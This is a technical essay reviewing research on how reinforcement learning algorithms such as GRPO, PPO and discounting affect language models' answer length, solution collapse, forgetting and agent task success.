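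When choices share parameters, the outcome can also depend on which situations come up in training. In *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024) studied simple linear controllers trained from a few starting states. Infinitely many controllers are optimal for those states, and the one that policy gradient found depended on how widely the system moved about from them. In the comparable supervised problem, gradient descent typically finds the solution with the smallest parameters, but policy gradient did not find the smallest-parameter controller here.

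### Collapse onto one solution

Real training estimates the gradient from a handful of samples, which adds randomness. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) used GRPO to train a softmax policy for 300 steps on a toy problem with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. When one correct output was more likely than the other two at the start, the policy ended up producing almost nothing else. When all three started out equally likely, the policy also collapsed onto one of them, but which one varied by chance. If a sample happened to contain one correct output more often than the others, training made that output more likely, so it appeared more often in later samples.

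An output can also become too rare to recover. With eight attempts per group, the long fix appears in about a third of groups when its probability is 5%. If its probability falls to 1%, it appears in about 8% of groups, so training rarely has an example to reinforce. Two runs from the same base model could therefore settle on solutions of different lengths if the short and long solutions began at similar probabilities.

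A KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent this collapse. Dymetman trained a tiny model that writes sequences of three tokens, with a reward of 1 when the first token equals the last. Nine sequences qualify. The model could see only the previous token when choosing the next one, so it couldn't represent the filtered model, which needs the third token to depend on the first. With a weak penalty, it put 97% of its probability on a single sequence of three identical tokens. It could represent policies much closer to the filtered model, but they succeeded less often, and a weak penalty gives closeness less weight than success. When Dymetman removed the restriction on what the model could see, exact gradient steps from the base model still led to collapse under a weak penalty, which neither sampling noise nor limited capacity can explain.

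### How close do trained models stay?

Shenfeld and colleagues wanted an experimental task that had many equally correct policies and was small enough to train to completion. They took MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and changed the question to whether the digit is even or odd. The network still answers with a digit, but any digit of the right parity counts as correct. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct.

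They first trained a small network on this task and on recognising pictures of clothes, then trained it further on the digits alone. Reinforcement learning rewarded any answer of the right parity. Supervised training used particular labels, for example 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Both methods can reach high accuracy, but reinforcement learning stayed closer to the starting network in KL divergence and lost less of its ability to recognise clothes. With either method, the loss of that ability depended on the divergence in almost the same way.

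The researchers then calculated the closest perfect labelling for each picture and trained a network on these labellings with supervised learning. It forgot even less than the network trained by reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning was biased towards nearby solutions, but it apparently didn't reach the nearest one.

The language-model experiments trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open model, on maths, chemistry questions and tool use. Reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty. At the same accuracy on the new task, it preserved the model's other abilities much better than supervised training did. To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions. GRPO and a simpler method that learned only from the model's own correct answers kept the model close to the base model. Two methods that learned from other models' answers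 moved it further away, including one that also learned from incorrect answers. Training on the model's own current outputs therefore explained the difference.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. One result fits the theory less well. Training on correct answers sampled from the base model itself, which amounts to one round of filtering and fitting, caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In theory, this method aims directly at the closest successful policy, so it should cause very little forgetting. Overfitting to a fixed set of examples is one possible explanation. Chen and colleagues found that drawing new samples at the start of each pass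 through the data substantially reduced forgetting.

These experiments support the claim that reinforcement learning finds solutions near the base model, but they don't show whether it keeps the ratio between equally good solutions. A policy that collapses onto the base model's most common good solution also stays near the base model. In our example, using only the short fix has a divergence of 2.30, against a minimum of 1.90. Imitating an outside solution that the base model writes once in 10,000 attempts has a divergence of 9.2, so a method that always collapsed onto the short fix would still stay much closer to the base model than imitation would.

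Evidence on the variety of answers points towards some collapse. Lochab and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on maths problems and compared GRPO with a modified version that gives more weight to rare correct answers. The modified version produced up to 45% more variety in the equations that appeared in correct solutions, with similar accuracy on a single attempt. So GRPO probably made the models concentrate on fewer solutions than necessary. But a model could lose much of its variety in equations and still give a mix of short and long answers.

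### Changing the base model first

If the base model's habits shape the result, changing them before reinforcement learning should change the result. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* with an artificial task, producing one particular film quotation. They prepared three versions of each model: one unmodified, one trained to make the quotation more likely, and one trained to reduce its probability to almost zero. They then applied reinforcement learning to every version, rewarding it for producing the quotation. The table gives the probability of the quotation before and after reinforcement learning.

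| Model | Unmodified | Quotation made more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% → 0% | 42.8% → 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% → 99.9% | 28.8% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% → 10.0% | 14.0% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% → 0.7% | 8.0% → 92.5% |

The suppressed versions stayed at 0%. The largest unmodified model failed completely because it never produced the quotation and so never received a reward for it. The pattern was similar on a single competition maths problem. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 3.9% to 10.2% correct, while a version with extra training on the answer went from 26.6% to 85.9%.

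A careful 20-step method may therefore go unlearned even if it succeeds more often than a 5-step one, because training will probably never sample it if the base model tries it only once in 100,000 attempts. Rewards for partial progress can help. When Clay and colleagues gave credit for intermediate steps in the maths problem, the unmodified model reached 92.2%, and some of its solutions differed from the one they had used for the extra training. The suppressed version earned more and more partial credit but still never reached the correct answer.

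Clay and colleagues varied the base model's overall success rate, so their experiment doesn't test what happens when two behaviours are equally successful. A direct test could start from two copies of a model that both succeed 15% of the time. One copy would produce a short fix of 200 tokens in 10% of attempts and a long fix of 800 tokens in 5%, and the other would have these rates reversed. If training keeps the base model's ratio, successful attempts should average 400 tokens for the first copy and 600 for the second. If training instead makes each copy settle on the fix it already produced more often, the averages should approach 200 and 800. Either result would show that the base model matters, but the second would also show that training greatly amplifies a modest initial difference.

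### Where habits of length come from

A base model learns its habits of length mainly from human text and from the demonstrations used in fine-tuning. Much human text is finished work. A published proof or a merged bug fix usually leaves out the failed attempts that came before it, so a model that imitates such text will probably tend to go straight to an answer. Other text does record long effort, such as debugging threads in which someone returns three days later to report that the cause was a missing comma. People also write about giving up, and many forum threads simply stop. (Text also contains people's choices between money now and money later, which a model might imitate when asked a similar question, but that is a separate habit from how long it works.)

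Demonstrations probably have a more direct effect on stopping, because each one ends where its writer considered the answer complete. A model fine-tuned on annotators' brief answers will start reinforcement learning with a different stopping habit from one fine-tuned on a reasoning model's output. For their supervised runs on maths, Shenfeld and colleagues used solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a model known for long chains of reasoning. A model that began reinforcement learning after such fine-tuning would already produce long, successful answers that could be reinforced.

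Training doesn't preserve all of these habits, because some of them affect success. Suppose that each attempted fix has a 20% chance of working, and that after a failed one the base model gives up half the time and tries again half the time. It makes 1.7 tries on average and eventually succeeds in a third of cases. If there is no step limit, a policy that never gives up makes 5 tries on average and always succeeds. Giving up earns 0, which is less than trying again earns on average, so training discourages the habit wherever it came from.

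The agent's behaviour after the tests pass is different. Suppose that each time they pass, the base model is equally likely to stop or to run them again, and that rerunning them does no harm. Both choices lead to a reward of 1, and no worse choice is available at that step. On average, neither the natural gradient nor the plain gradient changes these probabilities, so the trained policy would still do one unnecessary test run on average, as the base model did.

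A long transcript from such an agent would contain both retries it learned from the reward and extra checks it inherited from the base model. Neither shows patience in the ordinary sense, because the agent had no smaller, sooner reward to pass up.

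## How can the update rule favour longer or shorter attempts?

The last section assumed that each update follows the exact gradient of the success rate. Training software usually computes something slightly different, and some of the differences depend on the length of the attempt. These biases only change which policy training reaches, whereas a token limit, a KL penalty or a penalty for overlong answers changes which policies score best.

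### Dividing by the number of tokens

In its original form, GRPO averages over the tokens in each attempt before averaging over the attempts. If we ignore clipping (a limit on how far one update can move a probability), the update follows the gradient of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{A_i}{T_i}\sum_{t} \log \pi(y_{i,t}\mid x,\, y_{i,<t}),$$

where $G$ is the number of attempts in the group, and $A_i$ and $T_i$ are the advantage and the number of tokens of attempt $i$. Apart from the shared factor $1/G$, each token has a weight of $A_i/T_i$. In a group with as many successes as failures, the weights are:

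| | 100 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Success (advantage +1) | +0.01 | +0.0025 |
| Failure (advantage −1) | −0.01 | −0.0025 |

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that short correct answers are reinforced more strongly than long ones, so the policy drifts towards brevity when it answers correctly. It also drifts towards longer incorrect answers, because these are penalised less than short ones.

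Suppose the agent that sometimes reran the tests after they had passed can stop at 100 tokens or use 20 more on another run. Both choices lead to success, so the exact gradient favours neither on average. Dividing by length gives each token a weight of 0.01 if the agent stops and 0.0083 if it reruns the tests, so training slowly teaches it to stop. The effect reverses when an attempt is already bound to fail. Each token then gets −0.01 if the agent gives up at 100 tokens and −0.0025 if it fails at 400, so training teaches it to make failed attempts longer.

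For successes, this looks like a discount. But a discount has no effect on failures, whereas division by length actively favours long ones.

The last section's model mostly failed, with each failure taking 100 tokens, and began with twice as many 200-token fixes as 800-token ones. The natural gradient kept that ratio, so the average fix stayed at 400 tokens. If we divide each advantage by length and follow the natural gradient again, I calculate that the ratio ends at about six to one and the average at about 285 tokens. The shift stops there because the successes' advantages shrink to zero as the failures disappear. If the failures take 1,000 tokens instead of 100, training reduces them more slowly, so the bias acts for longer and the ratio ends at about 32 to one.

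Dividing by length can even lower the success rate. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, gives an example with three outcomes: a failure after 100 steps (10% of attempts), a success after one step (10%) and a success after 100 steps (80%). The average reward is 0.9, so a success has an advantage of +0.1 and a failure −0.9. Dividing these advantages by length gives +0.1 for the short success, +0.001 for the long success and −0.009 for the failure, with an average over all attempts of about +0.01. The plain softmax gradient lowers the score of every outcome below that average, and it lowers common outcomes most. The long success is the most common outcome, so its score falls more than the failure's. As a result, probability moves from the long success to the short success and also to the failure.

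The example is extreme because the reversal requires the short success to be about 33 times shorter than the long one. Schwab also proves that the natural gradient avoids the reversal when the policy can adjust every outcome separately. In a larger simulation, length-normalised training lost reward at first, then recovered and overtook training without normalisation.

Schwab also shows that in the three-outcome example, the length-normalised update isn't the gradient of any function of the policy's parameters. So training isn't gradient ascent on any objective, discounted or undiscounted. We can describe which lengths the update favours in a given situation, but we can't summarise its effect as a single trade-off between reward and delay.

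### Counting every token equally

The simplest correction is to stop dividing by length. Liu, Chen and colleagues do this in Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which adds up the terms for all tokens and divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the group's standard deviation, because dividing by it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions.

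Each token of a successful answer now gets the same weight, whether the answer has 100 tokens or 400. The longer answer gets four times as much weight in total, but this doesn't bias the update towards length, because the log-probability of an attempt is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Adding up the token terms therefore treats each attempt as one unit. In expectation, the update again points along the gradient of the success rate.

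Liu, Chen and colleagues compared the two losses by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on competition maths questions with a reward of 1 or 0. Under both losses, answers grew longer as the reward rose. Under GRPO, they kept growing after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this and made incorrect answers to the test questions substantially shorter. The researchers also checked five open-source implementations of PPO (an older algorithm, described below) and found the same division by length in all of them, although the published formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless.

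In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made a similar change for a different reason. In their runs, very long answers often contained gibberish and repetition, and dividing by length penalised these too weakly, so their loss averages over all the tokens in a group. The change raised the score on AIME, a maths competition, by only one point (from 41 to 42), but they found that it made training more stable and the growth in length healthier.

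Researchers disagree about whether this average is itself biased. Suppose a group contains four successes of 100 tokens each and four failures of 400 tokens each. All 2,000 tokens count equally, so the failures carry 80% of the weight and the successes 20%. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls this a bias and corrects it by averaging over the successes' tokens and the failures' tokens separately. Successes and failures then each carry half the weight, and tokens from short and long successes in the same group still count equally.

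The disagreement is partly about what a loss should balance. Dr. GRPO has the same 80-to-20 split, and its expected update is still correct. Giving both sides equal weight departs from the gradient of the success rate, but it might make training steadier. Huang and colleagues tested all three ways of averaging on two models and two sets of maths problems. None was best in every setting, and within each setting their best accuracies differed by less than 1.5 points. Their accuracies at the end of training differed by up to about three points.

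The bias can make answers longer or shorter, depending on the loss. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model with GRPO and with GSPO, a variant that computes clipping for a whole answer rather than for each token, changing only the loss. Answers grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO, although both losses divide by length. They attribute the shortening to GSPO's clipping, which discards more failures than successes, so the pull towards short successes has the larger effect.

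Their correction multiplies each answer's loss by its length, which cancels the division by length. With it, answers to test questions averaged 3,940 tokens instead of 2,611 for one text model, and 11,014 instead of 6,757 for another. The answers grew even though the reward included a penalty for those close to the length limit. Accuracy on AIME 2024 also rose, by 2.9 points for the first model and 6.9 for the second.

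The training problems also affected length. With GSPO, answers became much shorter on one collection of visual questions, but grew longer when the researchers added harder maths problems. If longer answers are more often correct, even an unbiased loss will favour them. *$\lambda$-GRPO* (2025) makes the weighting a number that the model learns during training. Zero is neutral, positive values favour longer answers and negative values favour shorter ones.

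### How PPO assigns credit

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) doesn't compare an attempt with others at the same prompt. It trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from an unfinished attempt. Write $V(s_t)$ for its prediction before token $t$. Without discounting, the surprise at token $t$ is the change in the prediction plus any reward that arrives:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

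*Generalized advantage estimation* (GAE) then gives each token credit for its own surprise and for later ones, with a weight that shrinks with distance:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

λ is between 0 and 1, and is commonly set to 0.95. At that value, a surprise at the final token contributes 36% of its size to the advantage 20 tokens earlier and 0.6% to the advantage 100 tokens earlier. At λ = 1, it contributes fully to the advantage at every token, and the advantage at token $t$ equals the final reward minus the prediction at $t$.

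λ differs from discounting because it shrinks later surprises rather than later rewards. If the value model's predictions were exact, those surprises would average zero and λ would not change the expected update. So λ can favour longer or shorter attempts only when the value model makes errors, or in combination with something else in the loss.

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, argue that PPO does create such a preference in practice. Consider an attempt of $T$ tokens, and let $R$ be the surprise at the end, the final reward minus the last prediction. When λ is below 1, the weights on this surprise add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$ over the whole attempt, or 20 at λ = 0.95, however long the attempt is. The software then divides by $T$. Ignoring the value model's earlier errors, the average loss is proportional to

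$$-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}.$$

With a final surprise of −0.5, the loss is 0.01 for a 1,000-token attempt and 0.0025 for a 4,000-token one. With a final surprise of +1, the loss is −0.02 for the 1,000-token attempt and −0.005 for the 4,000-token one. Training adjusts the policy to lower the loss, so Fatemi and colleagues conclude that negative rewards favour longer attempts and positive rewards favour shorter ones.

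The $T$ in this formula comes from the software's averaging, not from λ. If the software added up the tokens' losses instead, the total would be about $-R/(1-\lambda)$ at any length. An update also only raises or lowers the probabilities of tokens that the policy has already produced, so it is a mistake to treat a lower loss for long failures as a reason to write them. A λ below 1 probably favours longer attempts more directly, by putting most of the penalty for a failure on the last few dozen tokens. These include the token that ends the answer, so the policy becomes less likely to stop there.

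At λ = 1, the main term becomes $-R$, which doesn't depend on length, but Fatemi and colleagues advise against this setting. In their analysis, the value model's errors can add up in proportion to length, which makes training noisy and may favour short answers whether or not they are correct. They also found training at λ = 1 slower or less stable. However, their bound on the errors is loose. At λ = 1, the sum of the intermediate surprises depends only on the first and last predictions, so it can't exceed the range of the value model's predictions.

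To test the theory, they used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, even with extensive sampling. Every attempt therefore earned the same reward, −0.5. During training, the answers grew longer and the loss fell.

The objective could not have favoured any of these answers over the others, so something in the update must have produced the growth. The result doesn't show that the falling loss was the cause, because a loss that the software divides by length will fall when answers grow for any reason. The value model must also have been wrong, because every surprise would have been zero if it had learned to predict −0.5 everywhere. Fatemi and colleagues argue that its predictions start near zero and stay too close to zero, which leaves a negative surprise at the end of each failure.

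They found the opposite trend on problems that the model sometimes solved. On three sets of four AIME problems, with initial success rates of 16% to 38%, answers became shorter as accuracy rose, under both PPO and GRPO. In another run, they trained the model with PPO on eight maths problems and tested it on 500 others. The average answer length fell from 4,842 tokens to 1,965, and accuracy fell from 84.2% to 81.0%.

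Average length can fall simply because long failures disappear, and this model's failures were more than three times as long as its successes. But that can't explain the shortening in the second run, because accuracy didn't rise. The new average was also well below the 3,518 tokens that the original model's correct answers averaged, so the model must have learned to solve problems in fewer tokens. Although the reward contained no term for length, bias in the update may not explain all of the shortening. A long chain of reasoning has more chances to go wrong or get stuck in a loop, so even an unbiased update can favour shorter ones.

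Fatemi and colleagues also dispute the account of GRPO by Liu, Chen and colleagues, objecting that a longer answer adds terms to the sum as well as increasing the number the sum is divided by. This is true of the loss as a whole, but the gradient at any single token is still scaled by $1/T$. Both groups predict that GRPO favours longer answers among failures and shorter ones among successes.

### When every attempt succeeds

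All of GRPO's length biases work through the advantage, which is zero when every attempt in a group succeeds, so the biases disappear in those groups. With eight attempts per group, this happens 43% of the time when the success rate is 90%, and 92% of the time when it is 99%.

A habit of taking many steps can therefore survive on tasks that the agent has mastered. If it always fixes a certain bug in 20 steps, training on that bug won't change that number. Training on other bugs still might, because the same weights produce all of the agent's behaviour. Yu and colleagues found that the share of prompts for which every answer was correct kept rising during training. Their recipe discards these prompts, and those for which every answer was incorrect, and samples others until the batch is full.

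When every advantage is zero, the reward doesn't change the policy, but a KL penalty still does. Fatemi and colleagues also ran GRPO with such a penalty on four unsolved olympiad problems. Every attempt earned the same reward, so the advantages were all zero, and the model's answers soon shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because the penalty is smaller for short answers. PPO had made the same model's answers longer on problems it couldn't solve, where every attempt also earned the same reward.

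PPO can keep changing the length of attempts even when every attempt succeeds. If the value model predicts 0.8 just before a guaranteed success, the final surprise is +0.2, and the update continues to reinforce the attempt. This effect disappears only when the predictions become accurate.

### Why did DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grow longer?

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, which it had trained with GRPO directly from a base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. Its answers grew steadily longer during training as its accuracy rose. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek attributed this to the model learning to use more computation, check its own work and backtrack. *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how several smaller projects soon reproduced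 the "aha moment", the point at which a model begins to reflect on its own reasoning.

If DeepSeek was right, the answers were longer because solving the problems took more work. An unbiased update would also have produced longer answers, and their length would be evidence of the problems' difficulty rather than of a preference for length.

Samineni and colleagues attribute longer answers to the loss function instead. They trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, correct answers grew only slightly, while incorrect ones first became shorter and then grew substantially. A simpler method that learned from both correct and incorrect answers gave a similar pattern, but when they trained only on correct answers, lengths stayed roughly constant. This fits the prediction that dividing by length weakens the penalty on long incorrect answers.

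Two details suggest that the loss isn't the whole explanation. Division by length should have made correct answers shorter, but they grew slightly longer. The model trained only on correct answers also solved about 54% of the test puzzles, compared with 71% for GRPO, so we can't assume that it reached the same ability while writing less.

Self-reflection is also weaker evidence of useful work than it seems. Liu, Chen and colleagues found it in DeepSeek-V3-Base, before DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to turn that model into R1-Zero. R1-Zero reflected more often, but its answers with reflection weren't necessarily more accurate. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, saw almost no checking or backtracking early in their model's training, but clear examples later.

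Fatemi and colleagues combine the two explanations. In their account, hard problems produce mostly negative rewards, and the bias then makes the answers longer. Some of the longer answers happen to reach the solution, and training reinforces them.

I think the evidence suggests that answers grow partly because longer reasoning helps and partly because the update rule favours length. Answers still grew along with the reward under Dr. GRPO, and the corrected version of GSPO produced answers that were both longer and more accurate, so at least some growth doesn't depend on division by length. But it is much harder to explain as useful work the growth that continued under GRPO after the reward levelled off, or the growth on problems with a constant reward. Training from a base model also doesn't have to produce very long answers. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes a trillion-parameter model trained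 this way. On AIME problems that it and four other models all solved, it used an average of 6,368 tokens, less than half as many as the others.

These experiments mostly used models far smaller than R1-Zero, so we can't use them to determine how much of its growth in response length came from each source. Measuring that would require repeating its training with only the loss changed, then comparing the lengths of correct answers to the same problems at equal accuracy.

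## What happens to a policy when a discount is added?

Researchers can measure the effect of the discount factor γ by training the same model on the same tasks twice, once with γ = 1 and once with a lower value. Few have done this, and Yang and colleagues describe a lower γ as a largely unexplored way to control the length of a language model's answers. In the existing comparisons, a discount consistently makes attempts shorter, but how much it lowers the success rate varies.

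A guessing game shows the effect. In *GEM*, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to find a hidden number between 1 and 50. After each guess, the model is told whether the number is higher or lower, so it can find the number within six guesses by halving the range each time. At γ = 0.9, the model learned this method. In an example from training at γ = 0.999, it used all ten guesses, including one on a number it had already tried.

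Liu, Sims and colleagues attribute the difference to the missing incentive to finish early. At γ = 0.9, a success on the sixth guess has a return of 0.59 and a success on the tenth has 0.39. At γ = 0.999, the returns are 0.995 and 0.991. But the second agent failed rather than just taking longer, and failure lowers the return at any γ, so indifference to delay can't fully explain its play. The discount probably also helped by giving training a clearer signal in favour of a method that was better anyway.

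### Shorter maths answers at the same accuracy

Ayoub and colleagues predict from their theorems that discounting with a γ close enough to 1 shortens successful attempts without making them rarer. They tested this by using GRPO to train four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on maths problems. A correct answer with $K$ tokens of reasoning earned $\gamma^K$, and following the required format earned a separate, undiscounted reward.

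$K$ excludes the final answer because, when the whole response was discounted, models sometimes dropped the formatting tags or left zeros off long numbers, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 point. A KL penalty kept the policy close to a recent copy of itself, because a policy that changes too fast can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. Shorter answers also give a model less text to learn from, so where this mattered, the number of attempts was adjusted to even out the total amount of text.

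The table shows some of their results. The two smaller models were tested on the same kinds of problems they trained on, while the two larger ones trained on one collection of competition problems and were tested on others.

| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
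| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Olympiad | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

Answers became 13% to 43% shorter across all twelve pairs of model and test. Phi-4's apparent gain on AIME is fewer than two of the 30 problems, so it is weak evidence that brevity improves reasoning.

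Accuracy stayed equal partly because of how Ayoub and colleagues chose γ. They lowered it as far as they could without reducing accuracy on the training problems, and among the settings that met this condition, they reported the one with the shortest answers. So they showed only that some discount preserves accuracy. When they tried a range of values with another model, Qwen3 1.7B, stronger discounts reliably shortened its answers but could also make them less accurate.

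Still, the results are good evidence that undiscounted training leaves unnecessary text in the models' answers. Qwen2.5 7B was wrong on only 9% of GSM8K questions. If the whole reduction in length had come from wrong answers, they would have had to shrink by more than 500 tokens each on average, so correct answers almost certainly became shorter too.

On AIME, Phi-4 got 86% of the problems wrong without the discount, so most of the reduction in length there probably came from wrong answers. A discount doesn't change the reward for a failure, so the model seems to have learned to write less in general, including on problems it couldn't solve.

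### The length tax

Ma and colleagues found that adding a discount did much more harm in agents. They trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on 90 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, with up to 50 turns per attempt. Their method, ProCredit, gives the rewards for partial progress described earlier.

ProCredit's advantage has two parts. One compares whole attempts, without a discount. The other credits each turn for the rewards that follow it, discounted by γ. The table shows the share of 168 test tasks that the agents completed, averaged over three training runs.

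| Training | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProCredit, γ = 1 | 71.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% |
| ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | 68.5% | 68.2% | 65.1% |
| GRPO (undiscounted) | 66.3% | 72.8% | 75.0% |

The discount lowered scores by about 3, 10 and 13 points. It also made the results less consistent. At 35B, the standard deviation between runs was 7.4 points with the discount and 0.9 without it, so three runs give only a rough estimate of the loss. Results from a related method, GiGPO, provide some confirmation. GiGPO normally uses γ = 0.95, and removing the discount raised its completion rate by about 5 points at 9B and 17 at 35B, but by almost nothing at 4B.

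With the discount, ProCredit's attempts were 9% shorter than GRPO's at 4B and 20% shorter at 9B. Without it (γ = 1), they were about as long as GRPO's.

Ma and colleagues explain the shortening with a simple result about the length tax. Suppose the agent inserts a turn that changes nothing, and let $D$ be the discounted value, seen from some earlier turn, of all the rewards that come after the inserted turn. Each of those rewards now arrives one turn later, so their value falls from $D$ to $\gamma D$. The earlier turn therefore loses credit of

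$$D - \gamma D = (1-\gamma)D.$$

At γ = 0.95, an extra turn reduces the value still to come by 5%, whether or not the turn was a useful check.

For example, an agent might read the list of alarms, fix three alarms in three turns, and declare the task complete. Success earns a reward of 1, and the three fixes together earn another 0.5. At γ = 0.95, the credit for the first turn is 1.27. If the agent reads the list twice before changing anything, the credit falls to 1.20. At γ = 1, the credit is 1.5 in both cases.

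The effect is easiest to detect when every attempt at a task succeeds. GRPO's advantages are then all zero, but ProCredit's discounted turn credits still differ. In 456 such groups of eight attempts from the discounted runs, the shortest attempt had the highest average turn credit 92% to 94% of the time, depending on model size. Recalculating the credits for the same attempts with γ = 1 lowered this to 5% to 16%. Chance would give about 12.5%.

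### Which tasks suffered?

Ma and colleagues sorted the test tasks by how often GRPO-trained agents completed them, to see which tasks the losses came from. Each cell gives the figure at γ = 1, then at γ = 0.95.

| Tasks | Turns, 4B | Success, 4B | Turns, 9B | Success, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18.4 → 15.5 | 93.3% → 92.6% | 16.4 → 14.0 | 95.2% → 88.6% |
| Medium | 23.9 → 20.2 | 73.8% → 69.0% | 21.5 → 18.0 | 78.7% → 64.8% |
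| Hard | 33.7 → 29.3 | 20.2% → 17.9% | 31.2 → 24.1 | 19.4% → 9.8% |

On easy tasks, the discount saved the 4B model about three turns and lowered its success rate by only 0.7 points, so those turns were mostly unnecessary. The 9B model's success rate fell by almost 7 points on easy tasks and by half on hard ones. The paper's conclusion that the discount barely affected success on easy tasks is therefore true of the 4B model but not the 9B model.

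Some of this loss is what a discount of 0.95 asks for. On medium tasks, the 9B model saved 3.5 turns, which makes each success worth about 20% more under the discounted objective. That almost exactly offsets the fall in success from 78.7% to 64.8%. On hard tasks, the model saved seven turns, which makes a success worth about 44% more, but it succeeded only half as often. It therefore did worse even by the discounted measure. (This is a rough calculation, because the average lengths include failed attempts.)

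The likely explanation is that the policy learned to finish quickly on tasks where this helped, and the habit spread to tasks where it didn't. In another experiment that supports this, Ma and colleagues applied the discount only in groups where every attempt had succeeded, so that it would only favor shorter successes over longer ones. Hard tasks would rarely produce such a group, yet the 9B model's attempts at them still became about three turns shorter, and its success rate on them fell from 19.4% to 15.4%. Over all tasks, this limited discount lowered the success rate by about 4 points at both 9B and 35B, but changed very little at 4B.

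In the theory of Blackwell optimal policies, preferring the shorter of two equally successful policies doesn't reduce success. But the theory compares complete policies, and training a model to make shorter attempts at one task also changes its behaviour on at least some other tasks.

### A milder discount for web research

In *IterResearch*, Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a web-research agent with γ = 0.995 per round and compared it with an undiscounted version. The agent rewrites a summary report each round instead of keeping everything it has read. The table gives averages over six benchmarks.

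| Training | Rounds per attempt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 16.45 | 45.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, no discount | 19.13 | 48.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, γ = 0.995 | 18.04 | 49.1% |

The discounted agent's attempts were 5.7% shorter than the undiscounted agent's, with similar accuracy. The discount removed only about 40% of the increase in length during reinforcement learning, presumably because further searching often helped to find the answer. On BrowseComp, the benchmark where the agent wrote by far the most, the discounted version was 1 point less accurate, which is close to the variation between repeated tests.

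A policy trained with a discount can also keep working for a long time when a task needs it. Chen, Qiao and colleagues limited their discounted agent's attempts to 32 rounds in training. When they allowed up to 2,048 rounds on a sample of BrowseComp questions, the agent used 80 on average and answered far more questions correctly than it did under tight limits.

### Why was the discount cheap in some runs and costly in others?

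The simplest explanation is that the discounts differed in strength. A delay of 20 turns reduces a reward to 36% of its value at γ = 0.95, but only to 90% at γ = 0.995. Ayoub and colleagues chose γ to avoid losing accuracy, whereas Ma and colleagues compared only 0.95 and 1. Ma's agents might have lost little performance at 0.995, as the web-research agent did, so the studies don't show that discounting always hurts an agent's performance.

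The effect of a discount also depends on the number of steps. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) describes training a model to solve maths problems in at most three turns, in which it could write and run code. Average accuracy on two tests was 45.4% at γ = 0.5, 45.1% at 0.7, 46.9% at 0.9 and 46.2% at 1. The paper's conclusion that the right γ is crucial seems too strong for differences of less than 2 points. Halving the reward with each turn did little harm, perhaps because the model could write up to 8,192 tokens in a turn and a discount per turn doesn't penalise long reasoning within it.

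Agents may also need their extra turns more than maths models need their extra tokens. A maths model can often skip a restatement or a second check and still reach the right answer, but an agent that skips a turn may never see the information it needs, or may miss the chance to fix a mistake.

Much of what undiscounted training teaches agents seems to be how to repair mistakes. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) put a base model and its GRPO-trained version in the same situations and compared their next actions. The trained model chose better in only 47% of situations in a coding task and 43% in a game about crossing a frozen lake. After the researchers inserted a wrong action, those figures rose to 67% and 66%. The trained coding agent recovered from the inserted mistake and succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared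 with 22.9% for the base model.

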